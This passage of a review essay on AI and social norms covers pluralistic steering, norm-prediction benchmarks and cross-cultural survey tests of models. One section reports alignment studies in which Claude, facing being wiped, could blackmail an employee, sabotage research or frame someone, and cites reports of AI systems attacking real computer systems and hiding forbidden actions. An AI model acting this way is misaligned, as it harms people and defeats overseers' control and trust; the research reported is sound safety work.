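For example, suppose three communities make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a population, and their comments lead the large model to assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 to the answer "yes, use her first name". The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.35.

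The method improved on simpler ones, but by very different amounts. Replies covered 68.5 per cent more of the relevant values on average, but even with the six community models, ChatGPT's replies included only about 29 per cent of the values on the researchers' list. When ChatGPT had to say whether a value supported an act, opposed it or could do either, its accuracy was 73.0 per cent with the method, compared with 65.9 per cent with a prompt that asked for diverse perspectives. Without the "either" cases, the gain almost disappeared (85.5 compared with 85.1 per cent). In predicting the most common survey answer of an American group, such as Republicans or people on low incomes, ChatGPT scored 56.4 per cent with the method and 53.1 per cent alone.

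The design is attractive because a developer can add a missing community without retraining the large model. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture brought the system's answers 6.7 per cent closer to surveys from Nigeria and Kenya, and adding one trained on descriptions of Asian culture brought them 5.2 per cent closer to surveys from Japan and India. These gains are small, and a single model is a crude way to represent a whole continent's people.

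A community's comment also may not reach the user. When the large model summarised the comments, its reply reflected only about half of them, and a third of the reply's sentences matched none. The large model therefore still has a good deal of influence over whose views appear.

### Tests of steering

Steering can replace a single default norm only if models can do it accurately. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested 17 models on 12,149 items from 6,919 subreddits, the topic-based forums that make up Reddit. For each item, the model received a community profile, a post and about four comments, and had to choose the comment the community liked best, as estimated from its votes.

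The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 38.6 per cent and Grok-4 37.3 per cent, while random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Accuracy was even lower for small communities, which pluralists most want to help. The test may be partly responsible, because votes also depend on when a comment appeared and how funny it was, and a community's own members might not score very highly either. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

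Predicting how opinion is divided within a community was harder for the models than picking its favourite comment. The best ranking score was 0.17, on a scale where 1 means that a model ranked the comments exactly as the community did and 0 means no relation. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest overall distance from the communities' distributions, but its ranking score was only 0.01, which could happen if it spread its predictions almost evenly over the comments. A model can look well calibrated on one measure even when its predictions show almost nothing about which comments a community prefers.

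GPT-4o seemed much better at the reverse task, identifying which community had produced a given pattern of preferences, with an accuracy of 84.3 per cent. But it kept 92 per cent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the preferences and left only the text, so it was mostly recognising what the community talked about. A model could likewise describe Korean food and holidays in detail without being able to say what a particular Korean family calls its grandmother.

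An earlier test, *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), gave somewhat better results. It used 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as one for parents and one for people who have chosen not to have children. The researchers showed models 12 examples of how a community would answer questions on a topic, then asked multiple-choice questions about it. The best of 13 models answered about 65 per cent correctly. GPT-4o had written the questions and the answer key from samples of comments, so the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues compare the models with a human accuracy of 81 per cent, but their detailed results give that figure as a measure of agreement corrected for chance, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

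Models are better at covering the topics people raise than at reproducing how people combine them. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), models wrote reviews in the roles of different people. Gemini 2.5's reviews covered 98 per cent of the topics that human reviewers raised, but every model's coverage of whole perspectives was considerably lower. A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models applying organisations' policies, found that in one field models reached similar accuracy although they differed widely in how closely their reasoning followed the policy.

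On this evidence, a pluralist system can shift its answers towards a group, but users should not yet assume that those answers represent the group.

### Stereotypes and minorities within groups

Steering a system to a group's norms requires knowing which group to choose. When users don't name one, the system might guess from a surname, a dialect or a city, and then treat a person as a typical member of a group she may not belong to. Even a correct guess may be unhelpful. For example, a Korean grandmother who has lived in Toronto for fifty years may want to be called only by her first name.

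The jury experiment suggests that group membership reveals little about how a person will rate a comment. The standard classifier had an average error of 0.90. The error fell to 0.81 when the model was given only annotators' groups, and to 0.61 when it was also given individuals' rating habits, so group information accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The experiment dealt with toxic comments, and groups may matter more for forms of address, but the result is a reason to prefer what people have said over the categories they fall into.

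Steering can also exaggerate a real difference. If 70 per cent of a group object to using the grandmother's first name, a model might estimate 50 per cent when no group is specified and 100 per cent when the group is named. The second estimate moves in the right direction, but its error is 30 points instead of 20. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to check whether naming a group brings a model closer to that group's real answers. They also want tests to include questions on which groups agree, where a model that predicts disagreement is stereotyping.

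Pluralists also reply that refusing to guess doesn't avoid the problem. A system that ignores the grandmother's background will apply its default norm to her, which amounts to guessing that she belongs to the group that norm fits best. It is better to let users name the group, or to ask them.

A model can identify a group correctly and still overlook the minorities within it. If it always gives a country's most common answer, for example, it repeats the majority problem on a smaller scale. Averages across groups can also completely hide a model's errors about each group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still correctly predict that 50 per cent of people overall prefer A.

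One option is to use smaller groups, but this soon leaves too little data for each group. Of the 11,262 annotators in the jury experiment's test data, only 54 were conservative Hispanic men. Another proposal is to show the range of views within groups as well as between them, but Wu and Bodhwani found no study meeting their criteria that had tested this for a country or a subgroup.

### Local norms that oppress

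Some groups' norms are unjust to their own members. Suppose the women in the partner's family serve the men and eat afterwards, and the user, a woman, asks where she should sit at dinner. A model that follows the family's norms will tell her to wait in the kitchen. Hateful groups may also want representation, and *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that somebody could train a community model on hateful posts and add it to the system.

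Sorensen and colleagues reply that developers may exclude some perspectives, such as hate speech, and may apply safety rules when deciding which answers are reasonable. That works for easy cases such as a neo-Nazi forum, which few developers would hesitate to exclude. The family at dinner is a harder case because it is neither dangerous nor unusual, and excluding every tradition that treats women and men differently would leave out much of the world.

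When the model is giving advice, a more promising reply is to separate describing a norm from recommending it. The model can tell the user what the family expects, mention that some women in such families object, and leave her to decide. This is less helpful when the system itself has to act, for example by drawing up the seating plan.

Whatever limit a developer sets on a group's norms, it can't come from those same norms. Pluralism therefore needs a principle that doesn't depend on any one group's approval. If that principle is only the developer's opinion, the system still has a single set of norms, though it applies them less often.

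### Matching or flattering the user

A model that adapts to everyone might tell people what they want to hear. For example, if it learns that a user likes informality, it may say that first names are fine.

That would be a mistake, because the grandmother is the one who may take offence. A pluralist system should steer to her norms or her family's, whatever the user would prefer. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish pluralism from personalisation, since predicting what one user likes doesn't show that a system represents a population's disagreements.

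The reply works less well for political questions. When a conservative asks about immigration and gets a conservative answer, steering has worked as intended, and Sorensen and colleagues count customisation among its main uses. Showing the range of reasonable answers gives some protection, because the user at least sees that others disagree. But a user who can choose between the two forms may well choose the more flattering one. The three forms therefore partly conflict, and somebody has to decide which to use for each question.

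### Communities as authorities

So far, communities have supplied comments, votes and ratings, while developers have decided what to do with them. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026) object to this arrangement in *Plurification in/of language technology*. They argue that adding more examples of "other cultures" to existing systems is not enough, because developers still define what counts as appropriate. In their view, a community should be an authority on its own norms, with a say in what a system is for, how to test it and who profits from it.

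One argument for representing many groups' norms is that community members know things a general benchmark misses. The same words can be respectful in one community and intrusive in another, and members can tell the difference and notice when a norm changes. The other argument is about fairness, since communities contribute language that makes a product valuable but often get neither payment nor control in return.

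Koch and Giunchiglia describe a machine translation project for African languages in which speakers helped collect and evaluate the data. Local knowledge of spelling, dialect and usage improved the systems. But the project published its data openly, so any company can now exploit it. Koch and Giunchiglia cite a proposal to put "sovereignty before openness", under which a community would first control its data and then share it on its own terms. This conflicts with most of the research described here, which depends on public data from forums and surveys.

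Community control would address the accountability complaint better than a jury of simulated annotators does, because members could change a model they disliked. But it would not protect minorities within the community. If a village's elders govern its language model, for example, the model may represent the elders' norms rather than the whole village's. Koch and Giunchiglia recognise that cultures are internally diverse and shaped by power, but their examples are more about communities' relations with outsiders than about disputes within them. Small communities may also lack the money and expertise to run a system.

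### Which groups, and who is asking

Designers of a pluralistic system still have to choose which groups to include. *Modular Pluralism* used six communities because suitable collections of news and social media already existed. The choice of groups affects the results even if every group is represented accurately. Wu and Bodhwani note that if a system weights perspectives equally, splitting one into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Weighting by population avoids this but lets large groups dominate.

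*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the groups whose welfare, rights or responsibilities a decision materially affects. This test works well for the grandmother, whose family is easy to identify, but much less well for a question about immigration, which affects nearly everybody. A developer could instead ask the public which groups to include, but would first have to decide whom to ask.

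The other open question is what a system should do when it doesn't know who is asking, which is usually the case. Bao and colleagues recommend that it ask for the missing information if the answer depends on it, present the different positions if people persistently disagree, and refer the matter to a responsible person if neither is enough. Current models seldom do this. In a pilot with 91 invented prompts, four models handled the difficulty properly in 13.7 per cent of their responses, and at least partly in 27.2 per cent. The prompts also covered missing facts and conflicts between aims, so the figures are not specific to social norms.

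Bao and colleagues suspect that current evaluations discourage such behaviour, because raters may find a question less helpful than a fluent answer. A chatbot that asked about family background before every reply would be tiresome. In the grandmother example, though, it would need only one sentence suggesting that the user ask their partner.

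## The case for limiting norms by principles and rights

If pluralists want to limit a group's norms, they need a principle that doesn't depend on the group's approval. A fourth view starts from such a principle. Its supporters treat a social norm as evidence about how to act, which a principle or a right can outweigh. An assistant drawing up a seating plan for the family whose women serve the men and eat afterwards should know the custom, because ignoring it may offend people, and offending them matters. But on this view the custom doesn't settle where the women sit.

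### Correcting judgments in both directions

Jiang and colleagues take their version from Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and she repeats this until they fit. Suppose she believes that guests should follow the customs of the house, and also that nobody should eat last because of her sex. At the dinner, these beliefs conflict. She might narrow her rule about guests, or keep it after learning that the women value the custom.

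Jiang and colleagues took the principles for their human-rights test of Delphi, described earlier, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. They assumed that every group has every right in the declaration, and counted any Delphi answer that contradicted this as evidence of bias.

Delphi's failures were rare but unevenly spread. It had none for groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or personality. Its failure rate was highest for groups defined by wealth or class, followed by people from particular continents or regions (2.96 per cent) and from particular countries (1.81 per cent). Delphi also denied some rights to wealthy, beautiful and non-disabled people, though less often than to marginalised groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it denied rights to privileged people because people seldom mention privilege except to criticise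 it.

Retraining Delphi on corrected answers to the public's questions roughly halved the failures. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" had already reduced them much more without retraining, and the retrained model's failure rate on that wording was 0.1 per cent. Delphi had apparently already learned from its annotators that people should have these rights.

Principles played only a small part in this repair. The researchers relied on their concern for justice to choose which questions to correct, but not to decide what the corrections should be.

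The hybrid of Delphi and Bernard Gert's ten rules uses principles more directly, though as votes and not as vetoes. When verdicts conflict, the program keeps the set that maximises

(total weight of the verdicts kept) + (number of conflicting pairs with at least one verdict dropped),

and then takes a majority vote among the verdicts that remain. Delphi's verdict on the original act has a weight of 3, and each verdict from a rule has a weight of 1. If four rule verdicts contradict Delphi's, dropping Delphi's scores 4 + 4 = 8 and keeping all five scores 3 + 4 = 7, so Delphi's verdict goes. If only one contradicts it, dropping Delphi's verdict scores 2 and keeping it scores 4. A single objection therefore cannot remove Delphi's verdict, even if it comes from the rule against killing.

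The hybrid's better results on hard cases are also only weak evidence that principles can correct common opinion. Jiang and colleagues took the majority vote of five annotators as the right answer. If a rule had overturned a prejudice that most of the five shared, the test would have counted the correction as a mistake. The program also never revises a rule in light of people's judgments, so it lacks one of the two directions of revision in Rawls's method.

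### Principles from ethics, facts from surveys

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, separate principles from norms more strictly. They argue that no set of purely factual premises validly leads to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do (the "is-ought" gap). If most people in a town refuse to shake hands with Roma people, for example, that fact alone does not establish whether a newcomer should refuse too. A developer could close the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to copy our values, but would have to defend that premise with more than facts about behaviour. Professional ethicists' opinions would be no safer as training data, because research has found biases in their judgments too.

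In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the same three researchers had already contrasted "mimetic" with "anchored" approaches to giving machines values. Their later paper describes how to anchor a system in three steps:

1. Write down an action plan, which consists of an action and the reasons that are supposed to justify it.
2. Derive a test proposition from an ethical principle. The plan is ethical only if this proposition is true.
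3. Find out whether it is true, using surveys, observation or machine learning.

One of their principles, generalisation, concerns what would happen if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. For an agent *a* with reasons *C* and action *A*, the test proposition is

◇ₐ P(∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*)).

Here *P* means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". The arrow links an agent's reasons to the action they are meant to justify. So *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s reasons still held. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren whenever it would shorten a trip, emergency or not. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might learn to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. A survey can measure whether drivers would react this way, but only the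 principle makes their reaction relevant to what the ambulance driver should do.

A second principle, autonomy, forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. The third, utility, requires the action that a person can rationally expect to do the most good overall, chosen from those that satisfy the other two. Under the autonomy principle, it would matter whether the women at the family dinner agree to wait, which the family's average opinion would not show.

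The procedure treats local norms as facts about how people behave. In some places, drivers expect others to pull into moving traffic from a side street, and they make room. In other places nobody expects this, so pulling out could cause an accident. The same utility principle can therefore permit a self-driving car to pull out where drivers expect it and forbid it where they don't.

The procedure depends heavily on how someone describes the reasons for an act. An ambulance driver could make almost any plan safe to generalise by adding enough detail about a particular day. Kim and colleagues try to prevent this by asking for the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act. They also require explicit rules in the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions. A general language model does not come with such rules, and the reasons it gives when asked may not be the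 ones that produced its reply.

### Standards for a role

Facts about what people want can mislead even a system with good principles. A woman who has always eaten last may prefer to do so because she has never had an alternative. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that preferences adapt to circumstances, and that oppressive norms can shape them against a person's own interests. They therefore propose aligning a system with standards for its social role instead of with preferences. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance.

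Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that post-training already works somewhat like this. When annotators compare two replies, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful rather than which they would personally enjoy. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, so the majority can be wrong about it. If most annotators fail to notice that a phrase demeans some group, a system trained on their ratings may use that phrase. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

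Their good assistant would admit when it was unsure what a user values and would not pretend to know the best option in a hard choice. It would leave room for the user's values to change, and it would refuse to help the user harm others. If a guest asked where to sit at the family dinner, it could explain the custom and the likely reactions, then leave the choice to her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. The result can differ from that of a vote. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that produced copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, and the agreed standard might give them a veto.

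Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deliberately use "agreement" to mean both a bargain between self-interested parties and principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A woman with nowhere else to live might accept a bargain under which she always eats last, although she could reasonably reject a principle that required it. Including bargains makes the proposal practical because it does not rely on anyone being unusually benevolent, but only the second meaning protects people who have little bargaining power.

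### Machines as seat belts

Talat and colleagues doubt that machines need to make moral judgments at all. A seat belt prevents injuries without any grasp of ethics, and they think developers can make AI systems safe in a similar way. They distinguish machines that operate within moral guidelines, as a car with safety features does, from machines that do their own moral reasoning. They would prefer that models mainly help people make decisions and that researchers reduce harms directly, for instance by studying how training data gives a model demographic biases.

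The comparison fits many systems, such as speech transcription programs. These should work equally well for every accent, and developers can achieve this without teaching them social norms.

This approach suits a conversational agent less well. A seat belt does the same thing in every crash, so its designers can decide in advance what it should do, but a chatbot's replies are acts towards a particular person. When a user writes that she laughed at her grandmother's funeral, the chatbot may reassure her, reproach her or change the subject, and any of these could be unkind. The early chatbots in the ProsocialDialog tests condoned leaving an overdose unreported, while chatbots that changed the subject disrupted harmless conversations. A system needs some idea of what people find demeaning to follow even a simple guideline such as "do not demean the user".

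Developers also cannot easily confine a chatbot to assisting with decisions. Jiang and colleagues note that millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions, and many of those decisions are about how to treat someone.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. A chatbot has to predict how people would judge the laughter, but it does not have to judge the woman. Developers can also place some limits outside the model, for example by denying it access to a user's bank account. Such a limit does resemble a seat belt, because it works whether or not the model understands its purpose.

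### Teaching reasons instead of examples

If a chatbot must interpret principles, its developers need a way to teach it those principles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. They tested the model with fictional dilemmas in which it acts on its own. In one, it learns from emails that an employee is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In others, it has an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

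The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour after different kinds of extra training. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Cases like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar cases, with answers that also discuss the ethics | 30 | 3 |
| More cases of the same kind | 85 | 1 |
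| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1 |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much material resembling the test, although in the advice conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit of the model's conduct. Training directly on cases like the test had improved test scores but not results on such audits.

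These results suggest a weakness in datasets such as Social Chemistry, which contain many judgments but few reasons. The LLaMA model described earlier agreed less with Social Chemistry's norms after more training on the dataset's rules.

The principles Kutasov and colleagues used also included respect for norms. To produce better answers to the test-like cases, they gave the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. The most effective set told the model to prioritise "operating transparently within established societal rules and norms" and to speak out against rules it found unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans. A model that followed these instructions at the family dinner would object to the custom and then seat people as the family wished.

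It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

In a further experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic reports that models generalised better from later alignment training if they had first learned the content of the document describing their intended conduct.

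Blackmail and sabotage are wrong by almost any community's standards, so the experiments do not show whether a model that has learned principles would handle a seating plan well when a principle conflicts with a local norm.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, gives a less hopeful assessment. Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell why they acted. Kutasov and colleagues trained the models in the results above on explanations written for users, not on private reasoning, so a model could learn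 to explain itself well even in situations where it behaves badly.

The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some training methods generalize better than others, and Lindsey describes how far such training usually generalizes. Developers who want principles to limit norms have good reason to teach explanations along with examples, but they cannot yet rely on the trained behavior in unfamiliar situations.

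### What counts as respect

A principle such as "be respectful" gives a system little guidance until it has information about what people in a given place count as respect. Delphi correctly predicted that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean. A principle of respect could not have corrected that answer without a fact about India. Critics can therefore argue that norms determine what counts as appropriate, and that principles merely endorse the result.

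This objection is stronger for some principles than for others. Applying "Do not blackmail anyone" or the right of poor people to own property takes little local knowledge. Applying a principle of respect takes a great deal, but local norms do not have to define respect entirely, and if they did, the principle could never be used to correct them. In the town where nobody shakes hands with Roma people, a handshake is a sign of respect. A newcomer who holds a principle of equal respect can accept the town's view of what a handshake means, reject its view of who deserves one, and should then shake hands with everybody.

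The family dinner is a harder case because the women may disagree about whether the custom is unequal. Some may regard serving the meal as a position of honour, while others resent it. Even a system that knows the family's norms and accepts the principle of equal respect then has to choose between these interpretations.

Somebody also has to choose the principles, so a critic can fairly object that they replace the annotators' norms with those of whoever wrote the list. Jiang and colleagues call this choice a fundamental challenge, and say they used Gert's rules to show that the method works, without endorsing them. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson likewise do not defend the principles they chose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the company's own intentions, while DeepMind (2020) considered voting and public deliberation more promising.

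Even so, a short public list is easier to challenge than a prejudice spread across 1.7 million training examples. The Universal Declaration also has the advantage that no AI company wrote it. But if its authority comes only from the governments that agreed to it, it is a kind of majority norm too, on a larger scale. To use it against a majority, its defenders have to argue that people would have these rights even if most governments rejected them.

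## How well models know the norms of one society and of ninety

All four views depend on how accurately a model can predict what people in a particular place think. Even a system that limits norms by principles must predict what those people consider respectful. Recent models predict Americans' average opinion of everyday behaviour very well, but they are much worse at predicting how opinions differ between societies.

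### Predicting Americans' ratings

The survey behind the American evidence paired 37 behaviours, such as reading and flirting, with 15 settings, such as a church and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans rated the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each combination received about 40 ratings. Strimling and colleagues later asked GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's most advanced models in early 2025, to estimate each combination's average rating. They asked five times and averaged the answers.

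GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance in the average ratings and were off by a mean of 0.68 points. All 555 participants were further from the average ratings than GPT-4.5 was. Three other models did nearly as well in August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the average than 99.5 per cent of participants, GPT-5 was closer than 99.1 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer than 98.0 per cent.

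GPT-5 explained 91 per cent of the variance, slightly more than GPT-4.5, but its average error was larger, at 0.81 points. This can happen when a model puts acts in the right order but rates them all too harshly or spreads them too widely over the scale. An assistant needs only the right order to choose the politer of two options, but it also needs accurate ratings to decide whether an act is rude enough to mention.

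Some errors were large. The table gives Americans' average rating of each of five acts and how far each model's estimate was above or below it.

| Act | Americans | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
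| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who rated reading in church were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated it as a private activity that might disturb the service. If so, people and models were rating different acts, and a model could be right about the one it rated. Mumbling usually sounds rude, but in a cinema it is the most considerate way to talk. Films and novels may make kissing in a cinema seem more welcome than it is to the people in the next seats. These explanations are guesses, and the first doesn't fit GPT-5, which rated reading in church too high.

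Strimling and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison with individuals. The models predicted an average, but the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose half of Americans rate chewing gum in class at 2 and the other half at 6. The average is 4, so every participant misses it by 2 points, including any who know exactly how opinion is split. A model that answers 4 gets a perfect score, although nobody chose that rating.

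Disagreement of this size was common in the survey. The typical average rating had a standard error of 0.32, which with about 40 ratings implies a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). A spread that wide leaves plenty of room for personal opinion, even if, as the researchers argue, ratings mostly reflect what people take the shared norm to be. Beating all 555 participants is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the norm better than they did, though the 89 per cent figure doesn't depend on that comparison.

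A follow-up in 2026, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed the flaw by giving 320 people the same task as the models. They estimated the population's average ratings for the same 555 combinations, and six language models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each act were plainly right or wrong, even though the question was about an average. The claim that models know American everyday norms better than a typical person therefore holds up.

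Accurate predictions don't show that a model will follow the norms it knows. As the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) points out, models that have blackmailed a user in experiments would almost certainly have predicted, if asked, that people condemn blackmail.

A model that is accurate on average may still not know what happens after somebody breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models predict more punishment and intervention than people do, and underestimate how often communities respond with restraint or try to repair the damage. A user who has offended her neighbours and asks what to expect may therefore get a fair estimate of how rude she was but an overly harsh prediction of their reaction.

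### Errors that models share

In the 2026 follow-up, averaging the estimates of several models reduced error only a little, because the models made similar errors. Individual people made much worse estimates, but their errors differed, so averaging their estimates improved accuracy greatly. Panels that combined people and models did substantially better than panels of either alone.

The reason is the one that made the ox's thick coat a problem for Galton's crowd. If *n* estimates have errors with the same variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

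σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Averaging shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. In the earlier study by Strimling and colleagues, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.49. At that mean correlation, averaging four equally accurate models would reduce the typical error by about 21 per cent, and averaging a thousand would reduce it by about 30 per cent. Averaging the answers of four equally accurate people with unrelated errors would halve the typical error, and averaging those of a hundred would cut it to a tenth.

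*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found the same pattern with 18 language models and 40 people. It used a statistic that is 0 when two respondents' mistakes are unrelated and approaches 1 when they get the same questions wrong. The average was 0.39 between people, 0.86 between models and 0.55 in mixed groups.

Shared errors matter for anyone who uses one model to check another. If three models all underrate how appropriate it is to read in class, the user could mistake their agreement for confirmation when it may come only from similar training. A few people, even poorly informed ones, can be a better check than another model.

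### The survey of ninety societies

Unlike the American studies, the Global Study of Everyday Norms makes it possible to test directly whether models know how norms differ between cultures, because people in all 90 societies rated the same acts. The 150 acts include kissing, arguing, bargaining and reading a newspaper in situations such as a library, a bus and a job interview. According to *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, most of the behaviours and all the situations came from a smaller survey twenty years earlier, so that researchers could also measure change.

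Between July 2023 and May 2024, participants answered in a local language, using one of 41 translated questionnaires. The median number of ratings for each combination of act and society was 54. Participants also said whether somebody who disapproved of an act would find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The organisers did not ask participants in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia about kissing.

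Eriksson and colleagues used the survey to test GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had each model estimate the average rating of all 150 acts in all 90 societies, using the prompt described earlier, and then asked two separate questions about the estimates for each act:

- **How far apart does the model put the societies?** The researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 means that the model's differences are as large as the real ones.
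- **Does it put them in the right places?** They correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. A correlation of 1 means that the model reproduced the pattern of differences exactly, whatever their size.

An invented example shows how the two measures can give different results. Three societies rate laughing at a funeral, and three models predict the ratings.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Ratio | Correlation |
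|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| First model | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Second model | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Third model | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The first model ranks the societies correctly but makes them too similar. The second gets the size of the differences right but wrongly makes B the strictest society. The third makes both mistakes. All four real models also made both, and their correlations were even lower.

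| Average result | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of estimated to measured spread between societies | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Correlation across societies, for one act | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Correlation across acts, within one society | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Share of a society's respondents further from its average than the model was (per cent) | 55 | 46 | 82 | 58 |

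The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. Gemini's correlation of 0.33 means that its estimates accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation between societies in how they rate a typical act, and Claude's 0.23 means about 5 per cent. Eriksson and colleagues first found that GPT-5 understated the differences between societies. They then publicly registered a prediction that the other three models would do the same, and all three did.

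The comparison in the last row has the same flaw as the American one, because respondents gave their own opinions while the models predicted an average. This gave the models an advantage, but in a typical society fewer than half of the respondents were further from the average than GPT-5.4, and in one society only 2 per cent were.

### Accurate within societies, inaccurate between them

The correlations can be as high as 0.83 to 0.87 within societies but only about 0.27 between them because societies agree about most of what the survey asked. People nearly everywhere approve of laughing at a party more than of laughing at a funeral, for example. The post *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* describes broad agreement across cultures on which behaviour avoids harm, keeps formal occasions dignified and makes sense in its setting. A model that gave every society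 the world's average ratings would therefore do well in each one, even with no information specific to that society.

This also limits what the American result shows, because some of the 89 per cent must reflect knowledge of norms that hold almost anywhere, such as not fighting at a family dinner. To show that a model knows American norms in particular, a test would have to focus on acts that Americans judge differently from other people.

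Stretching the estimates to correct the understated differences would probably make them less accurate. A forecaster who knew nothing about how societies differ would do best to give them all the same rating, which produces a ratio of 0. To minimize squared error, the spread of the estimates should equal the true spread multiplied by the correlation between the estimates and the true values. With a correlation of 0.27, the best ratio is about 0.27, and GPT-5's was 0.49. Given how weakly the models' estimates matched the true pattern, the differences they estimated were if anything too large. The models lack accurate information about which societies differ from which, and in what direction.

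General caution about extreme numbers does not explain this either, because within a society the models spread their ratings of different acts a third to a half more widely than people did, or slightly more. They also rated behaviour 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable on average than people did.

Flaws in the survey could explain some of the disagreement. Its participants were mostly students who were easy to reach. Eriksson and colleagues corrected the correlations for chance variation in the survey and in the models' answers, but this raised them only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Having GPT-5 predict the ratings of university students specifically raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. On three questions about values, such as belief in God, the survey's national averages correlated at between 0.73 and 0.85 with those from surveys of representative samples. If the survey measured everyday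 norms about as well, a perfect model would score around 0.8 rather than 1, which is still far above the models' scores.

The differences between societies follow a pattern, so poor predictions can't be excused by calling the differences too irregular. According to the Global Study, societies that put more weight on individual freedom and care than on loyalty, authority and purity are more permissive in general, especially about vulgar acts, but stricter about acts that inconvenience others in a particular situation. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) used a simple model based on a similar idea to predict 76 per cent of the variance in judgments of 19 contentious behaviours in 42 societies. That figure isn't comparable with the ones above, because it includes how much concern each behaviour raises everywhere, but it does suggest that better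 predictions are possible.

### Kissing, flirting and talking

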